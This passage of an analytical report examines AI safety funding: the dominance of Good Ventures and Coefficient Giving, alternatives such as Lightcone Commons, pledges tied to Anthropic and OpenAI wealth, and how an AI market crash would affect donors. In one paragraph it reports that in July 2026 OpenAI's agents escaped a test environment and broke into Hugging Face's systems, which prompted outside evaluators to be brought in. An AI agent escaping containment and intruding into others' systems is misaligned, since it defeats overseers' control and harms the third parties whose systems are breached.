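Moskovitz's explanation also implies that he kept most of his power after the restructuring. He and Tuna still provided most of the organisation's money, so the staff still depended on them.

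Another participant thought Habryka was right about the short term but too pessimistic about the long term. They guessed that many think tanks had started with one patron and gone on to advise many funders, with a reputation separate from the patron's. The participant named no examples, and the comparison is imperfect because anyone can read and judge a think tank's papers, while a donor cannot judge a grant that an adviser never mentions.

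Later evidence partly supports both sides. Open Philanthropy openly recommended projects outside Good Ventures' limits to other donors. Staff who put Moskovitz's reputation first would have been unlikely to advertise work he had turned down.

Lightcone's experience fits Habryka's prediction better. According to Lightcone, Coefficient Giving's staff still could not recommend a grant to Lightcone in December 2025, although they were advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. Either none of these donors wanted to support Lightcone through Coefficient Giving, or the staff did not feel free to ask them.

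A list of grants in areas closed to Good Ventures would help to settle whether the added donors are independent, but Coefficient Giving leaves most grants funded by other donors out of its public records. The Navigation Fund, which is outside Coefficient Giving, took over grants for wild animals and invertebrates, and this is the best-documented case of a funder stepping into a closed area. The fund has its own backer and makes its own decisions, much like the separate organisation that Habryka had recommended.

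More donors now get advice from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that Coefficient Giving will make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, and more from dozens of other funders it advises. Some of these funders have billions of dollars to give. If nearly all of the $1 billion forecast for Coefficient Giving is Good Ventures' money, the couple's share of the field in 2026 is close to 65 per cent, the top of the range estimated earlier.

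A donor who wants independent advice may struggle to find it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked in AI safety grantmaking. If they direct the $1.6 billion forecast for 2026, each handles an average of $27 million to $53 million. A new organisation would probably have to recruit from the same group, perhaps from Coefficient Giving itself. Its staff would no longer have to worry about Moskovitz's reputation, but they would bring many of the same contacts and opinions.

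On Lightcone Commons, the platform run by Habryka's organisation, evaluators vet applications and look for new projects, and each funder decides whether to follow their advice. Funders who like the same project can split the cost. They promise nothing in advance and can leave at any time. Applicants can therefore seek funding without depending on Coefficient Giving's staff, but Moskovitz was among the platform's first backers, so it has added more independent judgement than independent money.

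### Shared reputation

Moskovitz wanted more funders, although FTX's presence had not shielded him from blame. He wrote that spreading risky grants among more funders would reduce some of the risks some of the time, and that others could share the work of making and defending decisions.

New donors have since faced old criticism. When Anthropic announced a large charitable fund in October 2026, the former White House official Taylor Budowich attacked the beliefs of the people behind it. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Budowich cited a 2010 post for GiveWell's blog in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared how bad it is for an adult and for an infant to die.

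The fund had nothing to do with Good Ventures, but the criticism concerned effective altruism, which Good Ventures also supports. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) similarly discussed the new AI fortunes alongside the collapse of FTX. If the public sees these donors as one group, each can suffer for a grant another made.

One participant in the 2024 discussion worried that extra funders would lead to more grants for projects that embarrass everybody. A careful funder that dominates a field can stop most of these projects, but when there are several funders, a rejected applicant can try the next one. The participant thought FTX had given money so quickly that it funded some bad projects, which made Open Philanthropy look bad too. The participant considered better publicity and more varied funding desirable but did not expect the movement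 to get both.

Simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. Suppose each funder decides independently, approving 70 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of harmful ones, and a project needs approval from only one funder.

| Independent funders | Chance that a good project gets money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 10% |
| Two | 91% | 19% |
| Five | 99.8% | 41% |

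With five funders, a good project is almost certain to be funded, but a harmful project is four times as likely to be funded as it would be with one funder. If all the funders follow the same adviser, the chances are the same as in the first row, however many funders there are. Real funders fall somewhere between these two cases because they talk to one another and read the same applications.

The extra harmful projects matter more if they can cause a scandal, which can harm every organisation in the field, than if they only waste one donor's money. In 2024 the participants had FTX as an example of too little restraint, but groups such as Lightcone and Wild Animal Initiative were about to show how relying too much on one funder could also do harm.

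By November 2026 the worry about restraint had returned. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) had a sense that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022", in which funders give money to people who then choose the final recipients. Young was describing an impression of the mood and did not establish that grants had become worse. The post asked for examples of harmful grants from the earlier period so that new funders such as Lightcone Commons could avoid the same mistakes.

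Young also wanted a way to report problems that accounted for how those problems affect the whole field, but did not know how to keep it from having a chilling effect. One reply suggested an "AI safety court" that could judge allegations on behalf of many events and programmes. Such a court could restrain harmful projects even if no funder were dominant. It would also concentrate a great deal of power, so a wrong verdict could shut somebody out of much of the field.

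### Who holds the Anthropic shares

Moskovitz (Open Philanthropy), Tallinn (the Survival and Flourishing Fund) and Bankman-Fried (the FTX Future Fund) were all early investors in Anthropic. Their funds made grants separately, but the donors behind them had a stake in the same AI company.

Tallinn has said that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz's policy was similar. He accepts that it is fair to criticise people who fear AI for investing in it, but argues that Anthropic would probably have found other investors if he had refused, because well-known founders have no trouble raising money.

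*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report on Moskovitz's stake from the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Moskovitz had helped get the company started and had served as a nonvoting board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally from selling them. The shares were worth billions of dollars when trading began. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

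Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He thought AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

The transfer dealt with the couple's personal profit, but it did not necessarily make AI safety funding less dependent on Anthropic. If the nonprofit kept the shares and pays for AI safety grants, its budget will rise and fall with the share price. If it sold them or supports other causes, the link is weak or absent. Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders cannot tell which is true or check whether it funds groups that assess Anthropic's models or campaign for rules on AI companies.

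Coefficient Giving's promise to the Against Malaria Foundation covers equity it receives in the future from its own investments, but does not mention the shares Tuna and Moskovitz had already given away.

For those future investments, the arrangement does separate AI safety budgets from the value of AI companies. If a company that Coefficient Giving supports becomes very valuable, the gain will pay for mosquito nets, while AI safety budgets lose only the original investment if the company fails. The malaria charity does not expect cash from the gift for some time.

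### Pledges and grants from AI wealth

Far larger sums may come from people at AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10 per cent of that each year would amount to $37 billion. According to The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Berger's forecast of roughly $40 billion a year is essentially the same estimate.

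Ransohoff thought the amount could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Donors would have to give about 13.5 per cent of $740 billion in assets each year. The estimate therefore depends heavily on share prices, which can also fall.

Very little of this money had reached nonprofits by late November 2026. A founder may promise shares years before giving them to a charitable account, and the account may hold them for years before a nonprofit receives anything.

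| Source | Promise or plan | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged, but not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | About $75 billion at the listing price | Planned |
| Anthropic's employees | Personal donations, which the company matches | No public total | Some already give, but many cannot yet donate most of their shares |
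| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion of spending in 2026 | A 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion to $220 billion | No published list of its AI safety grants |

The founders' figure comes from *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) and implies that the seven together owned about $140 billion of shares at the listing price. An Anthropic employee pointed out on the effective altruists' discussion site that nothing legally obliges the founders to keep their promise. The range for the OpenAI Foundation reflects valuations of OpenAI from about $500 billion to $850 billion.

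Employees have done more than make pledges. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation matching, and the company could add three dollars for each dollar that some early hires gave. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported a large non-cash charity expense in the company's accounts. Such an expense can show that shares are moving towards philanthropy, but not that any nonprofit has money to spend. Many employees must also wait until spring 2027 to sell or donate most of their shares.

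The promised money may not all arrive quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expected AI donors to act with more urgency, because they believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise.

The money will not all go to AI safety, either. Anthropic said its Public Benefit Fund might address the effects of AI on jobs, and that much of the company's safety research would stay in-house. At least one co-founder planned to give to a government savings programme for American children. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small share could transform it. Five per cent of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, more than the total forecast for the field in 2026.

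This would make AI safety less dependent on Good Ventures. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on one funder, and expected medium-sized donors to be especially important. Thousands of employees could disagree about what to fund, perhaps more often than seven founders would.

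However, their wealth would still come from one company, and the Anthropic employee expected their donations to be significantly biased towards it. This bias could arise without any donor interfering. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a contributor described the temptation to flatter people who are about to become rich. The contributor had met Bankman-Fried and, even after FTX collapsed, felt reluctant to insult him in case he became influential again. A researcher hoping for a grant from Anthropic's staff might be just as careful about criticising Anthropic.

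This matters because some grantees investigate AI companies. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in analysts from Redwood Research and METR, another nonprofit that tests AI systems. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, whose main funders made most of their fortune from Facebook. If shareholders in Anthropic or OpenAI paid for such work instead, a favourable report on their own company would be harder to trust.

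### If AI companies lost most of their value

A funder's loss in a crash is the share of its assets in AI companies multiplied by the fall in those companies' value:

Loss = share in AI companies × fall in their value

Suppose the companies lose 80 per cent of their value. A funder with 20 per cent of its assets in AI loses 0.20 × 0.80, or 16 per cent. One with 80 per cent in AI loses 64 per cent. This assumes that their other investments hold their value. They might not, because AI companies have become a large part of the stock market. The last column below shows the losses if everything else falls by 30 per cent.

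| Share of assets in AI companies | Loss if only AI companies fall | Loss if other assets fall too |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 40% |
| 80% | 64% | 70% |

The formula does not include the number of donors. One field might have a single donor who gives $100 million a year and has 20 per cent of their assets in AI, while another has five donors who each give $20 million a year and have 80 per cent of their assets in AI. The second field has five times as many effective funders. If all the donors give a fixed proportion of their assets, and AI companies lose 80 per cent of their value while other assets hold theirs, funding falls to $84 million a year in the first field and $36 million in the second.

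Donors could protect their grantees after a crash by giving away a larger proportion of their assets. A donor who normally gives 5 per cent a year would have to give about 6 per cent to maintain the same grants after a 16 per cent loss, and almost 14 per cent after a 64 per cent loss. The more exposed donor could keep this up for a few years, but would use up the fortune much sooner.

In October 2026, in questions written for a meeting on AI safety strategy, Chen asked how likely such a crash was, with Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies losing perhaps 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. About five people with relevant knowledge commented. One had asked Claude for an estimate and got 10 per cent, but would have guessed higher. The 10 per cent figure is a rough guess, and another commenter suggested using AI forecasting systems to produce a better forecast.

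Chen listed the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies as exposed, along with Tallinn and Moskovitz. The same crash could therefore hurt both the established funders and the newcomers who were supposed to reduce the field's dependence on them. One commenter had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the rest of the economy too, but was not sure whether to believe it.

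According to another reply, the losses might not matter much, because funding would be "worth much less in that world". If share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, the most dangerous systems would probably be further away. Chen agreed that a crash would probably make rapid AI self-improvement less likely in the near future. Safety researchers would have more time, and might need less money each year.

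How much a crash would matter therefore depends on its cause. Chen also imagined a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's system. Anthropic's donors would then lose most of their wealth while AI continued to advance. After a serious accident, investors could likewise sell their shares just as the public demanded more safety research. The Next Web similarly warned that a fall in AI shares could shrink the budget for outside scrutiny as the need for it grew.

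Donors who are free to sell their Anthropic shares can reduce the danger by diversifying. One contributor to LessWrong argued that people investing this philanthropic money from scratch would put only a small fraction of it into Anthropic. One reason to keep some shares is that they would be worth most if Anthropic succeeded, when AI safety grants might be especially valuable. But the contributor found it unclear whether those grants would do more good in that situation or less.

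A crash would also hurt organisations that have grown because of Coefficient Giving's faster spending. If the new fortunes disappeared before their owners gave them away, these organisations would have higher costs than in 2024 and might again have only Good Ventures to ask for funding.
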